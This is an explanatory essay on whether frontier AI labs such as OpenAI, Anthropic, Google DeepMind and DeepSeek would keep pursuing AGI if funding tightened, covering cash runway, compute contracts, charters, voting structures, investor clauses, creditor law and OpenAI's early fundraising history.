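# Would frontier AI labs keep pursuing AGI if their funding tightened?

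## The question, the labs and who pays for them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI, DeepMind and a few other companies were founded with the stated aim of building it, and they and their rivals now train the most capable AI models. Some of them spend far more on this than they earn. OpenAI is on track to spend about $45 billion more in 2026 than it takes in, according to figures from The Information carried by CNA (2026). Investors, lenders and parent companies cover these gaps, and any of them could decide to stop.

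A yes or no would leave out most of what matters about whether the labs would keep pursuing AGI if that money became scarce, because a lab could respond in several ways without changing its mission statement. It could keep its aim but take four years to do what it had planned to do in two. It could keep to its schedule by selling itself to a buyer with cash. Or it could keep releasing models but drop the research that isn't tied to a product.

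OpenAI's fundraising in late 2026 gives the question some urgency. According to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), OpenAI hoped in September to raise $30 billion from investors, but by 1 December it was struggling to complete a round of up to $20 billion. Its rival Anthropic had raised more than $100 billion on the stock market in November.

### The terms

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the best level available. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run those models, and R&D compute is the part used for training and experiments rather than for serving customers. Labs buy so much compute because more of it has so far produced better models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as betting that compute will remain important, backed by hundreds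 of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investment.

Labs define AGI in different ways. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A later OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans". The difference matters when money is tight, because under the Charter's wording a company can count much ordinary commercial automation as progress towards AGI.

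A funding crunch is a period in which a lab cannot raise the money it planned for on terms it would accept. A lab that raises $20 billion may therefore be in a crunch if it has signed contracts expecting to raise $30 billion, while a much smaller lab that raises $1 billion may not be.

Cash burn is the cash an organisation spends in a period beyond what it takes in. It can differ greatly from the loss in the accounts. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of that to a non-cash accounting charge on instruments that convert into shares. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow for the same period at positive $3.9 billion.

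A compute commitment is a contract to buy or rent computing capacity over several years. For example, Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports from the company's prospectus. Labs have to book much of their capacity years ahead, before they know how much customers will use. Some of these contracts are conditional, so the announced total can be more than a lab ends up paying.

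How long a lab can hold out without new money is its runway:

runway in months = available cash ÷ cash burn per month

Suppose a lab has $12 billion in the bank, spends $2.5 billion a month and receives $1.5 billion a month from customers. It burns $1 billion a month, so its runway is 12 months. If revenue drops to $1 billion a month, the burn rises to $1.5 billion and the runway shrinks to 8 months, although the lab's spending hasn't changed. Now suppose that $1.5 billion of the monthly spending is compute under contract. Even if the managers cut everything else, including salaries, and somehow kept their customers, the lab would still burn $0.5 billion a month and have a runway of at most 24 months. Compute commitments therefore limit how much a lab can save by slowing down, at least until the contracts run out or the supplier agrees to new terms.

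### What a shortage can change

A funding shortage can change a lab's pace, methods, owner or goal. People often fail to distinguish these changes when they argue about whether a lab has "given up on AGI".

Pace is the easiest thing for a lab to give up, since it can slow down without announcing anything. Outsiders would see longer gaps between models, fewer or smaller training runs, and postponed or cancelled compute commitments. But labs also slow down for other reasons. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. When OpenAI put off its stock-market listing in September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted to be able to make "confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). An outsider can't easily tell whether investor demand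 also played a part. A delay is evidence about funding only if something else indicates that money caused it.

Methods are how a lab works towards its goal: how large its models are, how much it publishes, and how it divides people and compute between research and products. A visible change in methods would be moving staff or R&D compute to products, or charging users in a new way. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, which took its first outside money in 2026, may be an early case. Some of its investors have pushed it to find more ways to charge for its products, and it is enlarging the teams that build AI agents, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Its founder says the goal is still AGI, which can be true even if its methods are changing.

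When a lab changes owners, different people hold the votes and appoint the board. The change can be an outright sale or a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, has belonged to his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Work towards AGI can continue under a new owner, and may speed up if the owner is rich, so a sale alone doesn't show whether a lab has given up that goal.

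A lab has given up the goal of AGI when it stops training frontier models or stops funding research that has no near-term product. A company that builds applications on other firms' models is therefore no longer pursuing AGI, even if it says otherwise, and neither is one that trains large models only to improve what it sells this year. A lab that skips one generation of models may only be slow. Observers can't tell a pause from an exit until the lab has gone a year or two without announcing a new model, or the people who trained its models have left.

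A lab can also make one of these changes instead of another. OpenAI set up a new legal structure in 2019 to raise more capital while it attempted to build safe AGI, as its co-founders Brockman and Sutskever explained in *The OpenAI Mission*. It changed the terms on which investors could own part of the company so that it could keep its goal and pace.

### Where the money comes from

Most start-ups raise money by selling shares to investors, who are not promised repayment but hope the company will be worth more later. Frontier labs have outgrown the usual buyers of such shares. OpenAI needs more than venture capital can supply and, according to Marketplace, has also raised money from large technology firms, sovereign wealth funds and mutual funds. Anthropic's funding rounds grew from $124 million in May 2021, led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, to $65 billion in May 2026, according to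 Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026).

Some of these investors are also suppliers. In 2023 and 2024, Amazon promised Anthropic a total of up to $8 billion, and it also became Anthropic's main provider of training compute. Such an investor has more reason than a pension fund to keep a lab in business, because it would lose a customer as well as its stake if the lab failed.

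Revenue from customers is the only source of funding that doesn't depend on persuading a financier. Anthropic's was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. This revenue also gives a lab an incentive to work on what customers will pay for soon, which may or may not lead to AGI.

A lender gets interest and its money back, but nothing extra if the borrower builds AGI, so it cares mostly about whether the borrower will have the cash to repay the loan when it is due. OpenAI plans to borrow, but the main credit rating agencies have not yet rated it, which Exame notes can make loans more expensive.

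Listing on the stock market gives a company access to a far larger pool of money. SpaceX raised about $86 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). But the market then reprices the company every day, and if its share price falls, each new share it sells raises less.

A parent-funded lab gets its money from a larger company's profits, so it has no investors of its own to persuade. Google DeepMind, which Google formed by merging DeepMind and Google Brain, is the clearest example. Meta also funds its AI work mainly from advertising profits. Such a lab can keep going through a bad year in the capital markets, but it depends on one group of executives who have other uses for the money.

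Governments so far play a small direct part in the labs discussed here. China's state-backed AI fund put about $150 million into DeepSeek, roughly 2 per cent of the round, though under earlier plans it might have led the investment. But The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that the fund was the only outside investor to keep voting rights.

| Lab | Main source of money, late 2026 | Stated goal |
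|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private investors, with growing revenue from customers | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
| Anthropic | Sales of shares, since November on the stock market, and revenue from customers | Develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent's profits | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, with AGI as the eventual prospect |
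| Meta | Its own advertising profits | Bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone |
| xAI | SpaceX, its owner, which listed in June | Understand the universe |
| DeepSeek | Its founder, and since 2026 outside investors | Build AGI and keep its models open |

Tighter funding would therefore mean something different for each lab. If private investors lost interest in AI tomorrow, OpenAI would be affected within months, while Google DeepMind might mainly find it easier to hire. A slump in online advertising would hit Meta first. The labs' finances are also linked. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for compute over terms that run into 2029, so trouble at Anthropic would reduce the income of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

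### Why the labs' own words settle little

The right-hand column of the table is a poor guide to whether the labs would keep pursuing AGI with less funding. Only OpenAI and DeepSeek put AGI in the goal itself. Google DeepMind describes its outlook in terms of "AI — and ultimately artificial general intelligence", but the mission sentence on its site, which appears for instance on Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI*, leaves AGI out. Anthropic's legal purpose, as stated in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), refers to "advanced AI". A company could satisfy that wording and still stop well short of AGI.

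OpenAI's mission also commits it to less than it appears to. In its Charter, the company commits to trying to build AGI itself, but adds that it will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others to build it. OpenAI could therefore stop training frontier models and still plausibly claim that it had kept its mission.

OpenAI has also changed the wording of its mission. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, collected the mission texts from the company's American tax filings for 2016 to 2024 and found revisions in five of those years. Gioino (2026) gives six changes in her headline, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, but she prints six versions, and so five changes. In 2018 the company dropped its intention to share its plans and capabilities openly. In 2024 it dropped the word "safely" and the claim to be "unconstrained by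 a need to generate financial return". Meanwhile, "digital intelligence" became "general-purpose artificial intelligence" in 2021 and "artificial general intelligence" in 2024. The stated goal thus became more specific as the company needed more and more money, while the language it dropped was about how it would work and for whose profit. This is suggestive, but a company can keep a goal on a tax form without doing much to pursue it.

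In April 2026 Altman published new principles for OpenAI, which readers can interpret in opposite ways. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found AGI much less prominent in them than in the Charter. But in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats the mission, including AGI, before setting out the principles, which he warns may change.

Labs also make many of these statements to people whose money they want. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to AGI, while he was raising more than $7.4 billion. The deal itself is better evidence of his commitment. He put in around $3 billion himself and had most outside backers accept a five-year lock-up and no votes. A founder who planned to follow his investors' wishes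 would have had little reason to spend so heavily to keep control of the research agenda. But Liang made this choice when investors were eager, and we don't yet know what he would do if they weren't.

Prospectuses have the opposite bias, because the company's lawyers write them with future lawsuits in mind. Anthropic uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in its filing, by the Los Angeles Times' count, but also tells investors that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve that purpose. Neither is much evidence of what the company intends.

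Better evidence has to come from situations in which someone had to give something up to keep pursuing the goal. Charters and investor contracts show who would have the power to change course, but not how they would use it. Labs that have already run short of money show how people responded, but most were much smaller than OpenAI. Earlier slumps in AI funding and mission-driven organisations in other fields add cases, but the resemblance is looser. Studies of how firms cut research budgets have large samples but include almost no frontier labs. Models that link compute to AI progress can estimate the delay, if one accepts their assumptions, but they take the labs' intentions as given. The squeeze on OpenAI in late 2026 involves the company and the sums in question, but it is only a few months old.

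## What charters, voting control and investor contracts commit the labs to

No founding document at OpenAI or Anthropic obliges the company to keep trying to build AGI when money runs short. These documents mainly set out who can decide to stop. Contracts with investors and suppliers can constrain a lab more, because it may lose money by changing course.

### OpenAI's Charter and its board

OpenAI came closest to promising continued work in the passage on technical leadership in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that to be effective at addressing AGI's impact on society, OpenAI "must be on the cutting ...", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Stopping the training of frontier models would be hard to reconcile with that statement. But the Charter also says OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first,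 and would start assisting it. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

A rival could not easily enforce this promise, because the Charter is a published statement rather than a contract, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the other project was safe enough and close enough to AGI. If funding tightened, that vagueness might even help OpenAI's managers, who could present a forced retreat as keeping the promise.

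The pledge may also be out of date. Euronews (2026) says the principles that Altman published in April 2026 appear to drop it, although OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Posts Five-Principle Framework for AGI, Altman Concedes Bigger Role* describes the principles as the company's most prominent statement of intent since the Charter. Altman promises in them to resist concentrating power in a few hands, and on his blog that month he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should hold alone. These views are about who should get the technology and don't indicate what OpenAI would do on half its budget.

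OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the Charter clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as checks on the company's incentives. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it restructured to make itself easier to invest in. The business is now a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors and can replace them. Investors who wanted less spending on research could not vote the board out and would have to persuade the Foundation, whose wealth consists mostly of OpenAI shares. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. That would protect a decision to hold back a dangerous model, but it has little bearing on whether to fund the development of new models.

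OpenAI's board has already failed once to make use of its formal control over the company. In November 2023 its directors, who had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable shares, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. The investors didn't need votes, because they could withhold money and the staff could leave. The dispute was over a chief executive, not a research budget, but both threats would carry more weight at a company short of cash.

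### What a public benefit corporation's directors owe

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Delaware law requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the specific public benefit in its charter, which Anthropic gives as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI. Under this wording, the board could defend either halving the research budget to stay solvent or spending far more on research than shareholders liked.

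Outsiders can do little about either. In a listed company, stockholders can sue over the balance only if together they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts uphold the decision if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Members of the public cannot sue over it.

Public benefit corporation status probably matters most when a board is selling the company. Directors who sell an ordinary Delaware company for cash must seek the best price they can reasonably get. Directors of a public benefit corporation can also weigh what the buyer would do with the technology, so the board of a lab in trouble could accept a lower bid from a buyer that promised to continue its research, or from one that promised to slow down.

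### Who could cut research at Anthropic

Anthropic did not think that legal freedom was enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as a way to give directors the accountability and incentives to balance profit against purpose when the stakes are highest. The trust is intended to have five trustees, with no financial interest in the company, and it chooses most of the board. Before the company listed in November 2026, it added a special share for its seven co-founders. Together with the ordinary shares, this makes five classes:

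| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary holders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | Founder LLC, a company for the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which covers three board seats |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the other four directors |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires |
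| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

If Anthropic's share price halved and several large funds wanted the company to give up long-range research, they could propose a resolution. They would lose by 49.9 per cent to 50.1 even if every other Class A holder backed them. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority directs the special share. Four founders can therefore outvote all the public shareholders, and two could do so if only three remained at the company.

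The funds might next try to change the board, but the founders' voting share decides three of its seven seats and the trust fills the other four. A hostile bidder would face the same obstacle. Anthropic tells investors that its structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

Anthropic's founders would also keep control through a bad funding round, because they hold 50.1 per cent of the vote however few shares they own and however many the company issues. At most companies, selling new shares at a low price reduces the founders' share of the vote. A new investor could still demand a say in Anthropic's research budget as a condition of a rescue, but the founders would have to agree.

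The founders would have personal reasons to listen to investors. The amended prospectus lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including certain stock options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If the price halved because investors disliked the research budget, each founder would lose around $10 billion on paper. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, so perhaps $2 billion of each loss would come out of what they meant to keep.

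The trust's power is less direct. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no power to dismiss Amodei. They can remove a Class T director and elect someone else, and four directors of their choosing could then replace the chief executive or rewrite the budget. If shareholders wanted research cut, the trustees could keep directors who refused. But they could also install directors who wanted less frontier research, on the ground that responsible development required it.

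In 2023 the trust chose one of Anthropic's five directors, and that number was due to rise to three, a majority, as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising targets, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Raising outside money therefore helped move control of the board away from investors.

It's less clear who would win if the founders and the trustees disagreed. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The Los Angeles Times finds it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided the founders were no longer devoted to safety and tried to correct them.

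The founders' share lapses about three years after fewer than three founders remain at Anthropic. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups with three-year terms, so that no single annual meeting can replace all of it. The trust will still choose the majority of directors. If the trust's special share ever passed to somebody with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

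This is strong protection against shareholders who want research cut, and no protection against founders or trustees who come to want the same thing.

### Payments that depend on AGI

An investor can also make contract terms depend on AGI. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, contained such a clause until 2026. Under the October 2025 version, OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had built AGI. If OpenAI owed, say, a fifth of $50 billion in annual revenue, verification would have saved it $10 billion a year. That gave OpenAI a reason to build AGI and to claim it early, which is presumably why the companies wanted a panel.

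The AGI clause seems to be gone. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved had not changed. But under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, published on 27 April, the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, so OpenAI owes the same percentage whether it builds AGI or stops trying. Willison (2026) and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both interpret this wording to mean that the clause no longer applies.

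Microsoft also keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The 2025 terms had allowed for the possibility that Microsoft would use OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself, within limits on computing power. If OpenAI ran out of money and stopped, Microsoft, its largest partner, would not have to start AGI development from scratch.

Amazon's investment may contain a similar condition, but nobody outside the deal has confirmed it. In February 2026 Amazon said it would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at first and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". The Information's *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* first suggested that these conditions could involve AGI or a stock-market listing. GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works* reports that, in its securities filing, Amazon blacked out the relevant milestone and the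 events that would cancel its obligation. Once OpenAI meets the milestone, Amazon could have to pay within five business days.

The two possible conditions would affect a lab very differently if funding tightened. If the condition is AGI, OpenAI would need its research to succeed to receive the $35 billion, and could not spend that money on getting there. If the condition is a stock market listing, managers would have a reason to make the accounts attractive to public investors, and cutting research with no near-term product is one way to do that.

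### Does a high valuation hold a lab to its goal?

Even without a clause, investors may have paid so much for the chance of AGI that the lab cannot afford to give up on it. Put roughly:

value of the lab = value of its existing business + (probability of AGI × value of the lab if it succeeds) − cost of the research still needed

When a lab's valuation depends on the prospect of AGI, its managers have strong reasons not to announce that they are giving up. For example, a lab might have an existing business worth $400 billion. If investors think it has a 10 per cent chance of reaching AGI, that it would then be worth $10 trillion, and that the attempt will cost another $200 billion, they would value the lab at about $1.2 trillion. Announcing that it was giving up would cut its value to $400 billion. Employees' shares would lose two-thirds of their value, and the company would have to sell three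 times as many shares to raise the same sum.

The argument's weakness is that the loss in valuation depends on what investors believe. A lab that moves researchers from long-range work to near-term products can keep its valuation as long as outsiders don't notice, and they might not notice for a year or more. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect labs to keep talking about AGI than to keep working on it.

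The argument is also least reliable when funding tightens because investors have lost faith in AGI. Suppose the investors in the example cut their estimate of success from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of AGI is then worth $100 billion and the research still costs $200 billion, so the lab would be worth $300 billion if it carried on and $400 billion if it stopped. Shareholders would now reward a retreat that they would once have punished. The argument would be more reliable if money became scarce because interest rates rose while investors still believed in AGI.

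Evidence on what investors are paying for is mixed. Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October 2026, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event. This suggests those investors were valuing the company on its revenue and costs. But Anthropic also told investors at the event that AI would transform every sector of the economy more than industrialisation or electricity did, so some of them may be paying for something close to AGI without calling it that. The prediction about how labs talk about AGI is also shaky, because OpenAI played AGI down in its April principles, only two months after it announced Amazon's $50 billion.

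Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep training. It said in a draft of its prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A lab that skips a generation may lose customers to a rival within months. This gives managers a reason to protect the next model from cuts even if they have stopped caring about AGI, but not to protect research that would only become useful three models later.

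Mowshowitz goes further and reads "closing the loop" as Anthropic's core business plan. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for a future stage in which AI agents could become capable enough to build and train models themselves. Mowshowitz takes the company to be saying that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. If he is right, a budget cut that protected the products at the expense of this research would, by management's own reasoning, cause the business to fail as well as the mission.

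The prospectus passages quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) support a weaker claim. Anthropic states there that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research", so it already relies on AI to build AI. But the statement appears in a warning to investors about what could go wrong if the models misbehave, and relying on AI for part of the research is a smaller commitment than staking the company on AI that does all of it. Mowshowitz's version may well be what the founders believe. It is also an optimistic belief for a company to hold about its most expensive activity, and it would be much less convincing if several years of spending failed to produce such a system.

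### What leaders have said and what they have signed

The best-known statements about spending were made when money was easy to get. In April 2024 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the TED conference that Google would over time invest more than the $100 billion that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning to spend on a supercomputer. That spring Altman told an audience at Stanford that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it stayed on course to create more value than that and could find a way to pay the bills, which it couldn't do in a funding crunch.

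Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the bigger risk. His remark deserves more weight than Altman's because he controls most of Meta's votes and can fund AI spending from its profits, though that control also lets him change course without anyone else's approval.

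Amodei has been more cautious about spending. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a lab would go bankrupt if it bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and then earned $800 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic listed, he promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". The promise commits Anthropic to slow down when safety requires it, but not to keep training models if money runs short.

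Unlike these statements, the compute contracts commit the labs to spending money. By the time it listed, Anthropic had signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost entirely for computing capacity, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Several of the contracts are non-cancellable, so the company owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Its payments to SpaceX's AI business alone will come to about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is running, which Hindustan Times reports Anthropic expected in December 2026. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

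A company that signs such contracts expects to need enormous computing power for years, but it doesn't promise to use that power for research. If customers' demand falls, the lab has already paid for chips that would otherwise stand idle, so a large training run costs little extra and research might hold up well for a while. If customers still want every chip but investors won't lend, each month of training means giving up revenue, and managers will feel pressure to cut research first.

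### When creditors gain the upper hand

Charters and special shares limit the power of shareholders, but not that of lenders or unpaid suppliers. Loan agreements usually contain covenants, such as promises to keep a minimum amount of cash or not to borrow more elsewhere. If a lab has promised to hold at least $10 billion and its balance falls to $9 billion, the lender can typically demand early repayment, even if the lab has never missed a payment and its founders hold a majority of the votes. In practice, the lender will often agree to wait in exchange for a higher interest rate or cuts to the lab's budget.

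Directors' legal duties change later than people often suppose. While a Delaware company is solvent, its creditors have only the rights provided by their contracts and general law. In *Credit Lyonnais v. Pathe Communications* (1991), Delaware's Court of Chancery suggested that directors of a company in the "vicinity of insolvency" owed their duty to the whole enterprise, not just its shareholders. Some lawyers took this to mean that boards had to start protecting creditors as soon as they foresaw financial trouble.

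The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that reading in *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007). The creditor had agreed to supply radio-spectrum licences to a start-up, Clearwire, which then ran short of money. A cloud company might be in a similar position if an AI lab couldn't pay for its contract. The court held that directors of a solvent company near insolvency must still run it for the benefit of its shareholders. Once the company is insolvent, creditors can sue the directors on the company's behalf for harm to the company. Creditors cannot sue directors directly for breach of fiduciary duty, before or after insolvency.

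A company is insolvent in this sense if its liabilities exceed the value of its assets with no reasonable prospect of recovery, or if it cannot pay its debts as they fall due. Payments for compute that a lab has ordered but not yet received don't usually count as liabilities on its balance sheet. A lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments can therefore stay solvent for years and then quickly become insolvent when it cannot pay a monthly bill. Anthropic is a long way from that, with $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

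Even insolvency doesn't oblige the board to stop the company's research. In *Quadrant Structured Products v. Vertin* (2014 and 2015), the Court of Chancery held that directors of an insolvent company have no duty to shut it down and pay out what remains. They may take a risk if they believe in good faith that it will make the company more valuable, even though creditors will bear most of the loss if it fails. A board with that belief could spend the company's last cash on one more training run.

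A lab running out of money would still need electricity and chips, and by then most suppliers would want payment in advance. If it filed for bankruptcy, its managers could usually stay in charge at first, and they could ask the court for permission to drop compute contracts, which would leave the suppliers with claims for damages that might be worth little. But a lender who financed the company during the proceedings would normally insist on a budget, and the court would have to approve any large sale of assets. Creditors would vote on a reorganisation plan, which could cancel the old shares, including those that give Anthropic's founders and trustees their control. A buyer who acquired only the models and the remaining contracts would have no obligation to continue the research or adopt the seller's public benefit purpose.

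## How the need for money changed OpenAI and DeepMind

The founders of OpenAI and DeepMind decided early on that they couldn't afford the research they had in mind, though neither lab has come near insolvency. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014. OpenAI's founders turned down a similar offer in 2018, and over the next seven years they gave up much of the lab's original structure to raise money from investors. Both labs kept training larger models with the stated aim of building AGI.

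### OpenAI outgrows its donors

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders regarded freedom from investors as an advantage. OpenAI (2015) wrote that having no financial obligations would let it focus on benefiting people. It promised that it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its backers had committed $1 billion, and it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

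OpenAI received about a quarter of the $1 billion pledged, counting computing credits and discounts. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't, according to an email that OpenAI (2024) published in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) puts the cash it received at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk. Microsoft and Google also gave at least $50 million each in computing credits and discounts, and Amazon gave $1.8 million.

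At first the gap hardly mattered, because OpenAI's founders didn't think they needed much computing power. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that massive computer clusters were less important. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, writing that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly and that a competitive lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before.

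In July 2017 he proposed increasing the number of GPUs, the chips labs use to train AI models, from 600 to 5,000, at a cost of up to $18 million over the next year. He estimated that Google Brain, then a separate Google lab, had around 100,000. He also expected OpenAI's hardware spending to grow exponentially, though he thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough for AGI.

These messages come from *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, which OpenAI (2024) published while Musk was suing it. OpenAI chose which emails to include, so they probably favor its side of the dispute. They are better evidence of what the founders believed about compute, since Musk expressed the same view in his own emails.

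### The offer OpenAI refused

In the summer of 2017 the founders agreed to set up a for-profit company, but then fell out over who would control it. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to be chief executive, own a majority of the shares and initially control the board. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk replied that he would no longer fund OpenAI until the two firmly committed to staying. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, then covered salaries and operations.

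This was a small funding crunch, because OpenAI's largest donor would provide money only on terms that the others wouldn't accept. In early 2018 Musk proposed another solution, moving OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. According to OpenAI, it would have had a budget of $1 billion right away and exponentially more later. The initial $1 billion was about seven times all the cash OpenAI ever received in donations. The team didn't want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board in February after telling them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

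The founders thus refused to put OpenAI under Tesla's ownership even though they believed they badly needed the money, but they also expected to find it elsewhere. Brockman had just told Musk that potential backers had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". He and his colleagues had also considered selling a cryptocurrency, but had dropped the idea. Tesla's offer would have been much harder to refuse if nobody else had been willing to fund OpenAI.

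OpenAI was not about to run out of money when it changed its structure. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that it should have enough for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Musk answered that several hundred million dollars more wouldn't be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". With two years of funding, OpenAI could have carried on as a smaller non-profit lab, but its founders wanted more money because they didn't want to fall behind Google.

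### The profit cap

In March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a for-profit company controlled by the original non-profit. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and the non-profit would get anything above it. OpenAI set the limit for first-round investors at 100 times what they put in (OpenAI, 2019).

TechCrunch calculated that an investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the non-profit would get the other $2 billion, but if it earned $800 million, the investor would keep everything. The first round raised more than $100 million, so its investors could receive over $10 billion before any of their returns went to the non-profit. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, which its founders expected if they succeeded in building AGI.

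OpenAI negotiated different caps with later investors. By 2021 Altman was saying the cap was in the "single digits", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The post also cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, an increase OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate a cap would double in about four years.

OpenAI gave up its freedom from financial obligations when it set up the company. The non-profit kept control, and board members with a financial stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI still intended to stay away from products. It wrote that it was focusing exclusively on new AI technologies and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI.

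That intention lasted about a year. OpenAI later explained that by 2020 it had to show that its technology could make money before AGI in order to raise more capital, so it built its first product. The need for money explains this change better than any other at OpenAI, because the company itself gives that reason. The product was paid access to GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times the size of the one OpenAI had released in 2019. OpenAI had therefore sped up its research towards AGI and started a business to pay for it.

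### What Microsoft got for its money

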